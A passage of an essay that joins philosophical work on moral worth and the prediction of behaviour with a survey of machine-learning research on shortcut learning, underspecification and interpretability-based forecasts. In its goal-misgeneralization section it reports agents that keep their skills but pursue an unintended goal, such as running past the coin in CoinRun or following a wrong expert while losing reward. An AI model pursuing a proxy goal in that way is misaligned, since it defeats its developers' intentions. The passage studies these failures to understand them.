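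She lacks competence. In Isserow's final account, a right action is non-accidental in the relevant sense if and only if the agent meets two conditions. The agent must act from a concern, for its own sake, with the action's rightness or its right-making features, and must competently bring the action about as one that is right or has those features. Competence, an idea Isserow takes from Gwen Bradford's work on achievement, requires justified beliefs about what one is doing. These beliefs can come from moral reflection or from something less intellectual, such as compassion. Even if John is an awful swimmer, he meets the competence condition because he is justified in believing that he should save the child.

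Isserow accepts that a person can satisfy all this and still be unreliable. She may have escaped widespread misleading information by luck, or have only slightly more justification for thinking her action right than for thinking it wrong. She may even make the wrong trade-off in very similar circumstances. Isserow gives the example of parents who rightly make enormous sacrifices for their children but are a little too devoted. They might refuse to let their children bear a very small burden that would greatly benefit many less fortunate children. We still praise the parents' sacrifices. If Isserow is right to endorse this practice, then knowing that someone's action had moral worth is a weak basis for predicting her next one.

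### Keeping robustness

*Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives* (Fearnley, 2022) adds a counterfactual condition to the right-making-features account. To deserve praise, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and it must also be true that she would do so in a range of other circumstances. Once she meets this threshold, she deserves more praise the more of these circumstances she would act well in.

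Part of the argument for this addition comes from cases of mixed motives. A politician volunteers at a food bank because she wants to relieve suffering and because it will help her career. On the right-making-features account, her good motive seems enough to earn her praise. But Herman had noticed that motives that favor the same action in one situation may conflict in another. Suppose the press plans to call the politician a hypocrite because her own welfare reforms sent so many people to the food bank. Fearnley concludes that she deserves no praise for volunteering if she would stay home in that situation and in many other ordinary ones where volunteering didn't suit her.

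Fearnley counts only *normal* circumstances, which are those that fit both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. This excludes cases like Aisha's. She runs a marathon for charity, but she would not have run it if she had fallen at the start line and broken her ankle, and nobody would hold that against her. Counting only circumstances close to the actual ones would not exclude her case, because a badly placed shoelace could have caused the fall. Journalists often ridicule politicians, and people think that the press should scrutinise them, so the hostile article counts. A dog and a group of strangers hardly ever need rescuing at the same moment, so that case doesn't count and the dog lover still deserves praise.

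In another of her examples, Kirke and Lola each receive a £500 bonus and donate it to UNICEF. Fearnley assigns rough strengths to their desires. Kirke's desire to do good is 50 and his desire to keep the money is 49, and he spends a few painful hours pacing before he donates. Lola's desire to do good is only 40, but she feels no temptation to keep the money and donates it at once. Fearnley uses the example against a proposal to measure praise by the strength of the good desire behind an act, which would rank Kirke above Lola.

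Whatever the right view about praise, anyone predicting their behaviour would do better to look at the margin between the desires. Suppose that the stronger desire always wins, and that a bad day adds two points to each person's desire to keep the money. Kirke's desire to keep his bonus then rises to 51 and he keeps it, while Lola still donates because her desire to do so is stronger by 38 points.

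Fearnley's condition covers only normal circumstances in which the act is still right. She answers Isserow's example of the devoted parents by asking whether they would make the same sacrifice in other circumstances of that kind. They would, so they keep their praise, and the occasions on which their devotion would lead them to do wrong don't count. The self-interested dealer can fail this test when the traveller walks in, because the fixed price is still the right price. The passer-by outside the museum can't fail it by helping an artist who turns out to be a thief, because helping is then wrong and the case doesn't count. Someone could therefore do very well on Fearnley's test and still help a thief from the same motive.

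The restriction to normal circumstances has a similar drawback. People often want to predict behaviour in emergencies precisely because emergencies are not normal, even though it seems fair not to judge Aisha by what she would do with a broken ankle. Fearnley says that the counterfactuals are a proxy for the strength of a motive and that their truth does not give an action its worth. This is close to Isserow's view of the poodle's rescuer, but under Fearnley's definition a person still deserves praise only if they would also act well in other circumstances.

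Sliwa imagines circumstances in which only a killing will spare Jean's friend embarrassment, and assumes that Jean would still act for the same reason. Howard objects that good people's motives change with their circumstances. A footballer who scores with a difficult shot might have missed with exactly the same kick if the ball had landed a centimetre to the left. The goal still isn't a fluke, because a good player would have kicked the ball differently. Similarly, Jean's lift isn't a fluke as long as she would have had suitable motives in the other situation.

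The answer then depends on whether she would. A decent Jean and a ruthless Jean could give the same lift for the same reason, and we couldn't tell them apart from the lift alone. To predict what either would do about the ex-boyfriend, we would need to know what determines which reasons move her, and when. Howard acknowledges that much more needs to be said about which alternative situations matter and what the right motives in them would be.

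### Reliability without worth

Philosophers call a condition *modal* when it concerns what could or would happen rather than what actually happens. Singh denies that moral worth depends on any modal condition. He thinks Kant's words "contingent" and "precarious" are misleading, because they suggest that the shopkeeper gets no credit because his fair dealing is unstable. Even if self-interest made him deal fairly with extreme reliability, he would deserve no credit.

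Arpaly had already imagined a world like that, in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. She compares the shopkeeper in that world to someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* because he loves scandal. The book is superb, but its quality is not why he reads it, and that would be true even if every scandalous novel were a masterpiece.

Singh holds that credit depends on a connection between the agent's motivation and the rightness of the action. A generous motive may lack this connection. For example, Dora goes to a concert because misleading evidence has convinced her that the proceeds will go to charity. They won't, but going is still the right thing to do because she once promised a friend that she would be there. She has forgotten the promise, so she keeps it only by accident. Her generosity is admirable, but it gives her friend no reason to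 expect her to keep her next promise.

Robustness is not sufficient for moral worth if Singh and Arpaly are right, and it is not necessary if Isserow is right. Customers in Arpaly's imaginary world depend on whatever makes fairness profitable, so they would learn more about how they will be treated by studying the market than by studying the shopkeeper's motives. Kant's claim that non-moral motives will *often* produce wrong actions therefore depends partly on how often those motives conflict with duty in the actual world, which an analysis of moral worth can't establish.

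### Single acts and lasting dispositions

Moral worth belongs to a particular action, while virtue belongs to a person's character over time. If a usually selfish man does one generous thing for the right reason, Isserow would credit him for it without concluding that he is generous. Calling him virtuous would be a claim about how he would act in new circumstances, but saying that his one action had moral worth is such a claim only on accounts like Sliwa's and Fearnley's, which make some robustness part of moral worth, and even then it covers a limited range of circumstances.

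Howard warns against separating the two completely, since people's actions normally come from their character. A songwriter with a trained ear may write a beautiful melody while thinking only that it is intriguing, but its beauty is still no accident. Howard argues that Huck's adventures with Jim have similarly improved Huck's character, and that he lets Jim go free as a result. If so, a single act can be evidence of a disposition, but an observer must know a lot about the person's history to interpret it correctly.

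A long record of good behaviour is evidence too, but it can mislead. Arpaly describes Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. This reflects well on him because it suggests that he is devoted to his students. But if he were only following a work ethic, and would have followed it just as blindly if he managed children in an unsafe fireworks factory, the same record would no longer reflect particularly well on him. A teacher who began to care deeply about his students only a few months ago may be as devoted as the Steve we first imagined. Arpaly also remarks that a fair-weather friend can last for many years when conditions are comfortable. Her example is a friend who has never wronged you, but who cheerfully informs on you when the Nazis come to power.

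The strength of a good motive matters as well as its content. Arpaly contrasts a woman who would keep helping others even if she were severely depressed with one who helps as long as she has no serious problems of her own. A third gives to charity because a fundraiser happened to call on a Sunday morning when her credit card was close to the bed. Arpaly insists that all three act for moral reasons, so an observer who identified only their reasons would miss the difference between them.

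Deep concern doesn't make people very predictable either. Arpaly cites psychological experiments as evidence, but she thinks ordinary observation shows it too. An activist who has devoted her life to global justice may be worse at returning borrowed books than a corrupt lawyer, and soldiers who are brave in battle are often afraid of public speaking.

People also go wrong in different ways, some because they care too little about doing what's right and others because they don't see what's right. In another of Arpaly's examples, Mary knows that she has promised to return a friend's book, but it is freezing outside and she wants to finish the novel she is writing. She sees what she ought to do but doesn't care quite enough to do it. A mother who runs her adult son's life can't see anything wrong with doing so, and still doesn't understand what "paternalism" means after people have explained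 it to her repeatedly. Caring more might get Mary to return the book, but it might only make the mother interfere more.

Knowing that a person lacks the right concern may predict her actions better than knowing that she has a good motive, because one serious gap is enough to produce wrong actions. Tal and Tierney give the example of a person who drives knowing that her brakes are faulty. It is no accident if she hits a pedestrian, and they think that people with motives like hers are very likely to commit similar wrongs in similar circumstances. A careful driver has the right concern, but she could still hit someone if she doesn't know that her brakes have failed.

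Arpaly makes a related point about politics, where it is hard to act well without being able to deliberate well. She thinks some of Hitler's voters were morally average people who fell for promises of jobs and order. She discusses Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* who joins the Nazi party while it is still a fringe group. He is young, uneducated and full of frustration and hatred, but he also wants social justice and is disgusted by corruption. After Hitler takes power, the party promotes Miklas, but he quickly discovers that injustice and corruption have grown worse. He publicly denounces the regime, knowing that this will destroy him. The concern for justice that helped draw him into the party drives him to denounce it once he knows what it does in power.

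## Shortcut learning and models that score alike but generalize differently

We rarely find out how a person with the same motives would have acted in slightly different circumstances. But researchers can rerun a trained model on an altered input, or train a hundred copies and compare them. Such experiments test the argument's first three premises: that correct behaviour is compatible with different operative reasons, that a model follows its operative reason on separating cases, and that deployment contains such cases.

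### Why training favours shortcuts

Training reduces the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two rules that give the same output on every training example have the same loss, even if they use different features. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, attribute shortcut learning to the labels, which give the right answer for each example but not the reason it is right.

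Researchers trained small image classifiers to tell drawings of foxes, which had triangular heads, from drawings of cats, which had round ones. They then removed the rest of the drawing and tested the classifiers on bare triangles and circles. Classifiers trained on 50 labelled drawings averaged 59%, barely better than guessing. Those also given a marked region showing the relevant part of the head averaged 77%. With 1,000 drawings, the averages rose to 85% without the marked regions and 92% with them. Some of the errors may have occurred only because the classifiers had never seen a shape on its own, but the marked regions evidently provided information that the labels did not.

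When two features fit the training data equally well, a model tends to rely on the one that is easier to learn. The usual loss for classifiers helps explain why. Each example pushes the model toward the correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that label. If p starts at 50% and the model quickly learns a cue that raises it to 99%, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A feature that takes longer to learn can then do little to reduce the loss further.

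Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect a substitute goal to be easier to learn if it uses simpler features or gives the model feedback more often than the intended goal does. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it learned. But we can't use ease of learning to predict which feature the next agent will learn if our only evidence that colour is easier is that this agent learned it. We would need to measure how easy each feature is to learn beforehand.

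### A copyright tag, a hospital and a word-matching rule

PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, was a standard benchmark for recognising objects. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on it. One was a neural network that had first been trained on a larger and more varied collection, and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. But heat maps of the pixels behind each decision highlighted the horse and rider for the network, and the lower left corner of the picture for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed for years.

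When the researchers edited the tag out of a picture of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse. This is what premise 2 predicts. The tag can't explain the whole score, though, since most of the horse photographs didn't have one. The classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at riding competitions. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought it would probably fail on real-world photographs, but they did not measure how often.

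The network, too, had learned a shortcut, using strips of blue at the edges of pictures to recognise aeroplanes. The strips came from the software that made its input pictures square, which filled the gaps by repeating the edge pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, these were usually plain blue sky.

In the pneumonia study, every image contained a clue to the hospital. Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three sources. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but only 0.815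 in Indiana. Ranking the same Mount Sinai and NIH patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, would have given 0.861. The classifier reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH when tested on each separately, where knowing the hospital could not help.

A separate network could tell X-rays from these two hospitals apart more than 99.9% of the time, so the clue was available, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia classifier used it. A preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), gives better evidence from an experiment that varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. Each training set drew on 10,000 patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the classifier scored 0.739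 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 at the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the clue therefore raised the ordinary test score and opened a large gap between that score and the one in Indiana. It's less certain that performance in Indiana got worse, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

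The original classifier's 0.815 in Indiana was also higher than the scores of classifiers trained only at Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725), which had no difference between hospitals to exploit. The original classifier had more training data than either, and the small number of cases makes this comparison uncertain too. Still, knowing that it used the hospital was enough to predict that it would score lower in Indiana than on its own test, but not that it would score lower than the other two classifiers.

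McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed a shortcut that models might take, then built a test for it. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That assumption gives the wrong answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

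The researchers looked for such cases in MNLI, a widely used training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. The word-matching rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for 261, or about one in every 1,500 pairs in the whole set. A model that always followed the rule would therefore lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on a similar test set. Training on the 261 pairs may not even discourage the model from using the rule. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation such as "not", so the model could keep the rule and learn a second shortcut for negations.

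The new test, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs. In half of them, word matching or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that was then among the best at this task. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. People recruited online scored 75% on pairs where the shortcut works and 77% on pairs where it fails, so the pairs where it fails weren't simply harder.

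BERT was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places, but right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". So q, the share of separating cases on which a model follows the wrong reason, was 100% for the swaps and 61% for these pairs.

The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS. Most of the models did very well on HANS after that, and BERT's score on the ordinary test hardly changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT had been able to learn a better rule, but the original data did little to favor one. The fix could also create new problems. In one version, the extra examples included passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence but none that did. BERT then got every passive sentence that did imply the second sentence wrong, probably because it had learned that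 passives never do.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what an agent seems to be trying to do. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

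They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but appears to use them for a goal other than the one developers rewarded. This can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. They trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that already did so. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

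Their other example is Gopher, a large language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each of which required asking the user for the values of two unknowns. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?".

The coin experiment also shows how hard it can be to estimate q, because an agent can get the coin without pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a program that chose at random between different ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. Learning to avoid monsters and lava could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent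 that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a little influence.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), always kept the coin in the rightmost fifth of the level but varied its exact position, and that was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. Spreading the cheese over a wider area during training helped, but the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. The number of counterexamples needed to remove a shortcut seems to vary.

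### Shortcuts in more recent models

Most of these models are small or old by current standards, and broad pre-training gives a newer model more features to rely on. That may be why the neural network, which had already learned to recognise several similar animals, recognised horses without the tag. But pre-training doesn't guarantee that a model will use the right feature, as BERT's results show.

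Models can also learn shortcuts without labels. Biecek and Samek cite 2025 work by Kauffmann and colleagues in which some of the best models that learn from unlabeled images still grouped some images by irrelevant features, such as text logos and fine-grained noise.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, give a more ambiguous example. They trained a network in the standard way on intensive care records. Its accuracy was 80.0% on average, but only 72.1% for the combination of race and gender on which it did worst. A shortcut that works for most patients could produce this gap, but so could a shortage of data on that group, and the study does not establish which did.

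None of this work measures how often the leading language models of 2026 rely on shortcuts. It suggests that the basic problem remains, but predicting how a particular model will behave would require testing that model.

### A cue that works 95% of the time

Suppose two models have to choose between two labels. Model A relies entirely on a cue, so its accuracy is the share of cases in which the cue matches the correct label, which is 95% in training. Model B uses the real feature, which is sometimes hard to make out, so it is right 90% of the time, in training and elsewhere.

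| Cases in which the cue matches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 90% |

The models tie when the cue matches in 90% of cases. Model A would score five points higher on an ordinary test, and it would still be the better choice if the cue's reliability changed slightly. The cue is useless at 50% and misleading at 20%.

The two models tie when Model A's rate of errors due to the wrong reason, p × q, equals Model B's error rate of 10%. Here p is the share of cases in which the cue does not match, and q is the share of those cases in which Model A follows the cue. Since q is 1, the tie comes at p = 10%. If Model A followed the cue in only half of those cases and was right in the rest, the tie would come at p = 20%, when the cue matches in 80% of cases.

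Deployment may also mix cases like the training data with cases from a new place, where the cue matches only half the time. If one case in nine comes from the new place, Model A, again relying entirely on the cue, ties with Model B. If more do, Model B is better.

Model A's answers might not change even if it also learned the real feature. If the cue and the feature err independently, only the cue is right in 9.5% of the training cases, and only the feature is right in 4.5%. A model that had learned both would therefore score highest by following the cue whenever they disagreed.

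D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a *structural* failure, because a model that uses only the right features can't get the best ordinary test score. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps sometimes using information that wasn't in the picture. The ink was therefore useful in the training data, but it would be missing if the classifier were used before a doctor examined the patient.

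### Equal scores, different rules

In other cases, the right rule and the wrong one score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind. The model a developer gets may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and any two of them gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. But on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an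 average of 19%.

This is strong evidence for premise 1. The models scored nearly the same and learned from the same examples, yet they differed greatly in how much they relied on word matching. Finding that one model relies on a wrong reason is therefore weak evidence of how strongly another does, even if the same developer trained both in the same way.

All 100 models shared some failures. None got more than 4% right on passive sentences like "The student was stopped by the doctor", which does not imply "The student stopped the doctor". Someone who tested only one model could have predicted how the others would do on passives, but not on swaps.

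D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in choices that didn't affect their ordinary test scores, then gave them *stress tests*, which check for specific behaviours the models will need in use. The models got different results on these tests, which suggests that models trained on the same data don't all learn the same shortcut.

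### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Other evidence suggests that hidden differences of this kind often matter little. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. On many benchmarks, plotting one accuracy against the other gave almost exactly a line after a standard rescaling. They tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, on a new set that other researchers had built in much the same way. Accuracy on familiar data accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new set. For satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured in the region where each model did worst, the figure was 98.4%.

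The models usually did worse on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Someone choosing between models for such a task could pick the one with the best ordinary score. Investigating the models' reasons would reveal almost nothing more about their relative accuracy.

Tumour detection was an exception. The researchers trained models on tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which had stained and photographed its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital's slides ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range narrowed when the researchers trained the models on heavily altered copies of the slides. This would make sense if some models had been relying on features like stain colour, though the study does not establish which features each model used.

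Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of when the line should hold. There are two classes of points in a space with many dimensions, and each classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. Moving to new data brings the two classes closer together, spreads the points out more, and pushes the classes in some random direction. Write z(a) for the value below which a share a of a standard bell curve lies. Then

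z(new accuracy) ≈ k × z(old accuracy),

where k depends on how much closer and more spread out the classes become, and is the same for every classifier. If k is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%. Both get worse, but their order stays the same.

The random push hardly matters because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on. If someone chooses the direction with the classifiers in mind, this no longer holds, and the line can break down completely. HANS is a change of this sort, since its designers picked sentences on which a suspected shortcut would fail. An unplanned change can have the same effect if it alters a feature that some models rely on.

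The line can also break for reasons not obviously related to shortcuts. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy on the original pictures accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. A scattered plot therefore doesn't prove that the models had different reasons.

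A tidy line also doesn't prove that the models had good reasons. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, discuss pictures in which birds usually appear in natural settings and cars in cities. A model that uses only the background will do well on these pictures and on new ones, however different they are in other ways, if the birds are still in natural settings. Only a picture like one of a bird in a street would reveal that the model relies on the background. Teney and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data without further assumptions about the task. A benchmark that recreates an old dataset by the same method is likely to reproduce the old associations too, so a near-perfect line on it is little evidence of how the models would handle a bird in a street.

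A line can also appear if all the models share a shortcut and lose accuracy together. Miller and colleagues found some evidence of a shared weakness when they tested models trained on a different dataset and never on CIFAR-10. These models lost less accuracy on the new pictures than CIFAR-10-trained models with the same score on the original ones. This suggests that part of the usual loss comes from something models learn from CIFAR-10, though it needn't be a shortcut.

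### What premise 3 requires

Premise 3 is that deployment contains separating cases, and an unfamiliar case isn't necessarily a separating one. Satellite images from later years were unfamiliar to the models, but ordinary accuracy still predicted how well the models would do on them. The important factor is how often the particular cue fails to match the correct answer in deployment.

A model that relies on word matching loses almost no accuracy on text like MNLI's. But it could be useless for checking who owes money to whom in a set of contracts, where swapping the two parties changes the meaning but not the words.

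The average can also hide differences between users. If separating cases make up 4% of all inputs, they might be spread evenly across users, or they might make up 40% of the inputs from a tenth of users. The total number of errors would be the same, but in the second case that tenth would experience nearly all of them.

For the classifier that relied on the copyright tag, evaluators would need to know how many new horse photographs lack the tag and how many photographs of other things have it. New breeds of horse and better cameras would make the photographs less familiar but wouldn't make the tag less reliable. If the photographer who used the tag started taking pictures of cars, the classifier could label the cars as horses.

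## Does knowing the operative reason predict behaviour on new inputs?

Most researchers who study shortcuts either see a model fail and look for the cause, or suspect a shortcut and write inputs on which it would give the wrong answer. A stricter test of the argument is to examine a model on ordinary inputs, predict what it will do on separating cases, and only then test it on them. *Position* (2026), an essay on studying how models develop during training, proposes a similar standard for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers have found a real mechanism, they should be able to predict behaviour on new inputs where that mechanism still works and rival shortcuts fail.

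### Counting or nesting

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on 270 small networks trained to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string satisfied two rules and every invalid string broke both, so a network could classify all such strings correctly by learning either rule. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

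The string "())(" separates the two rules:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network that counts them accepts it. A network that checks nesting rejects it because the first three symbols include two closing parentheses and only one opening one.

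All 270 networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in an improper order. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, as the counting rule would. Three rejected every string, as the nesting rule would, though 28 rejected at least 90%. The networks differed in the number of layers, a few other settings and the random numbers used in training.

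The networks were Transformers, the type behind most language models. Their *attention heads* carry information between positions in a text. Each head assigns weights to the earlier positions and takes more information from those with larger weights. Li and colleagues recorded these weights at the end of each ordinary string, where the network produces its classification.

They looked for heads whose weights picked out the positions where the closing parentheses so far outnumbered the opening ones. In the ordinary invalid string "()))", these are the last two positions. A network that counts parentheses needs only the totals, one opening and three closing, so a head that tracks these positions suggests that the network checks nesting. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it separated these positions from the others in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds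 of position.

The forecast worked fairly well. No single-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned to check nesting. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head, 96% went on to reject most of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also scored their forecasts by *AUC-ROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia classifier. Here AUC-ROC is the probability that a network from the nesting group gets a higher score than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. On networks the researchers had set aside, the forecast based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85. A forecast that used only training settings, such as the number of layers, and no measurements of the networks' internals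 scored 0.95.

When the researchers set aside every network with a particular combination of settings, the forecast from settings fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, because it was no longer based on any similar networks. The forecast from hierarchical heads still scored 0.73. A developer may therefore learn a good deal from looking inside a new kind of model, but little if they have already trained and tested many similar ones.

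Eighteen of the networks are a problem for premise 2, which holds that a model follows its operative reason on separating cases. On the new strings, these networks accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected any that began with a closing one. They can't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones and the networks scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, an evaluator could have correctly identified what these networks relied on in every ordinary test and still wrongly predicted how they would classify the new strings.

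### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

A pattern can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues *ablated* (disabled) them by forcing every head to spread its weight evenly over all earlier positions. They then gave the networks the new strings again.

The result depended on the kind of head. Some heads always gave more weight to positions where closing parentheses were ahead. Networks with these heads became worse at rejecting improperly nested strings after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads had been helping. Other heads gave more weight to those positions only if closing parentheses were also ahead at the end of the string, and otherwise gave more weight to the remaining positions. Networks with these heads became better at rejecting improperly nested strings after the ablation. The heads had interfered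 with nesting, even though they had predicted it about as well as the helpful heads did.

Li and colleagues suggest that the interfering heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or that they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. There is some evidence that heads change their behaviour, since a quarter of those that followed the more complicated pattern on ordinary strings switched to the simpler one on new strings. The researchers found the clearest interference when they sorted heads by what they did on the new strings. When they sorted them by what they did on ordinary strings, ablation tended to make networks with either kind of head worse at checking nesting. A forecaster with only ordinary strings therefore could not have confidently identified the patterns involved in that interference.

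A second experiment gives cleaner evidence that a pattern can be predictive without being a cause. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. A typical training statement was "My dog does like the ravens that do dance". A network could form the question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and in this statement both are "does". The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

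Fifty-nine of the networks had an early head that consistently gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary in ordinary statements. About 76% of these networks favoured the main auxiliary in the new statements. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too, so the head's presence was informative but far from decisive. Disabling the head changed the networks' behaviour on new statements by less than a percentage point on average.

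Ablating a component on familiar inputs can also be a poor guide to how much it matters on new ones. In the parentheses experiment, flattening all the attention weights lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings. An evaluator who disables a suspected wrong reason and sees no change on ordinary inputs therefore has little evidence that the reason will be harmless on new ones.

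### Checking whether the right mechanism is still at work

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) started with tasks that a language model usually gets right and that earlier researchers had at least partly worked out how the model does. They then changed the inputs in ways that should not matter and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong. Most of their experiments used a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters.

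| Task | What the model must do | One of the changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Give the name that a sentence mentions only once | Rephrase the question | 98% → 71% |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two limits | Add typing errors | 96% → 80% |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Use different example cities | 90% → 78% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Add the option "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% |
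| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Rephrase the request | 97% → 92% |

Suppose a language model has to complete "Maria and Tom were working at the shop. Maria decided to give a book to", where the answer is Tom. Models can do this by working out whether the name they need comes first or second in the sentence. Huang and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* to find the part of the model's internal state that carries this position. The method swaps candidate parts between two runs of the model and searches for one that changes the answer as swapping the position should.

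Their best method for predicting errors, *counterfactual simulation*, then works as follows:

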